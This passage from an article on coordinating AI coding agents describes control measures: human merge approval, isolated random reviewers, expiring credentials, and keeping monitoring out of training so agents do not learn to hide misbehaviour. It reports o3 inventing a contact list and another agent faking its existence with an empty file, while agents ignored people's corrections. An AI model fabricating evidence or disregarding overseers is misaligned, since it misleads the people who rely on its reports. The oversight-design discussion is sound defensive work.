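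The hand-off from agent 1 to agent 2 becomes the hardest part. If the shop trusts its agents, agent 2 can start as soon as agent 1's code passes the tests, while a person is still reading it. Otherwise, a person has to approve the code first, because agent 2 will read every comment and name in it. Agent 2 gets its copy of agent 1's request from the planner, not from agent 1. A four-hour review adds four hours to the whole schedule. The shop could avoid that delay by having agent 2 work only from the interface, as agent 3 does, but this would probably cause more conflicts in the code that both have to edit.

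Requests about the interface also become more restricted. Agent 3 fills in a form with fixed choices, such as the type of the new argument and whether it is optional, and a person writes the text that other agents see. A form with three questions and four possible answers to each allows only 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 different messages, far fewer than a paragraph of free text would.

A person, not an agent, now approves every merge, including those to the help pages. The shop still uses reviewing agents, but it picks each one at random after the author submits, and the reviewer and author can't contact each other. The tests run on a machine that no author can reach. Credentials expire when the task should be over, which also limits what an agent's helpers can do if they keep running after it stops.

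Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping the results of monitoring out of the agents' training. Otherwise, agents may learn to hide suspicious behaviour instead of avoiding it. An organisation that buys its agents from a developer can't do this itself, but it can ask what the developer does with the logs.

### When the integrator becomes a bottleneck

All this puts a lot of work on the integrator, and Cursor's couldn't keep up with hundreds of agents. If just eight agents each submit a change every 30 minutes, the integrator gets 16 an hour. A person who spends 10 minutes on each can read only 6, so the queue grows by 10 every hour.

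An integrator does several jobs, however, and most don't need a person. A program can merge the branches, run the tests and reject anything that relies on an old interface. Reid and colleagues suggest automatic checks for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect. If a quarter of the changes need a person, that is 4 an hour, and the same reviewer can keep up. A large project could also have a separate integrator for each component, and one more for the interfaces between them.

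Whoever makes a change shouldn't decide how risky it is. A rule based on what the change affects, such as money, personal data or permissions, is harder to get around. It will still misclassify some changes, and it might well have sent the sales report through the automatic checks. But the shop can recalculate a wrong report, which is why it makes sense to sort changes by whether they can be reversed.

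A fast-moving review queue can be a worse sign than a growing one, because tired reviewers may approve changes without reading them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend limiting each reviewer's load. When work exceeds the limit, the project slows down, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Both measures take time, and Cursor may have been right to accept some errors in an experimental web browser, but a payment service can tolerate far fewer.

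### What restricted communication costs

Agents seem to need particular information to write good code, and a designer can supply it without letting them talk freely. In CooperBench, removing free messages hardly affected success, whereas ParallACT's agents did much better when they could read each other's requests.

Reid and colleagues make a similar case for what they call structured handoffs, in which agents fill in agreed fields instead of writing a paragraph. In their invented example, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes the request on as ordinary text, and the booking agent guesses that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books an expensive ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure airport field would be blank, and the booking agent would stop and ask. A field for the unit of an amount could prevent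 the yen mistake in the same way.

Free sharing can also lower quality. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared folder, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. A record of who had created the file and what source they had used might have ended the search much sooner.

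However, forms cover only what their designer thought of, so they would probably have missed the price cache. If the agents are trusted, the form can end with a space for anything else that other agents should know, and the integrator can pass on what matters. If the agents aren't trusted, a person has to read those notes and rewrite the useful ones, and some warnings will reach the other agents too late.
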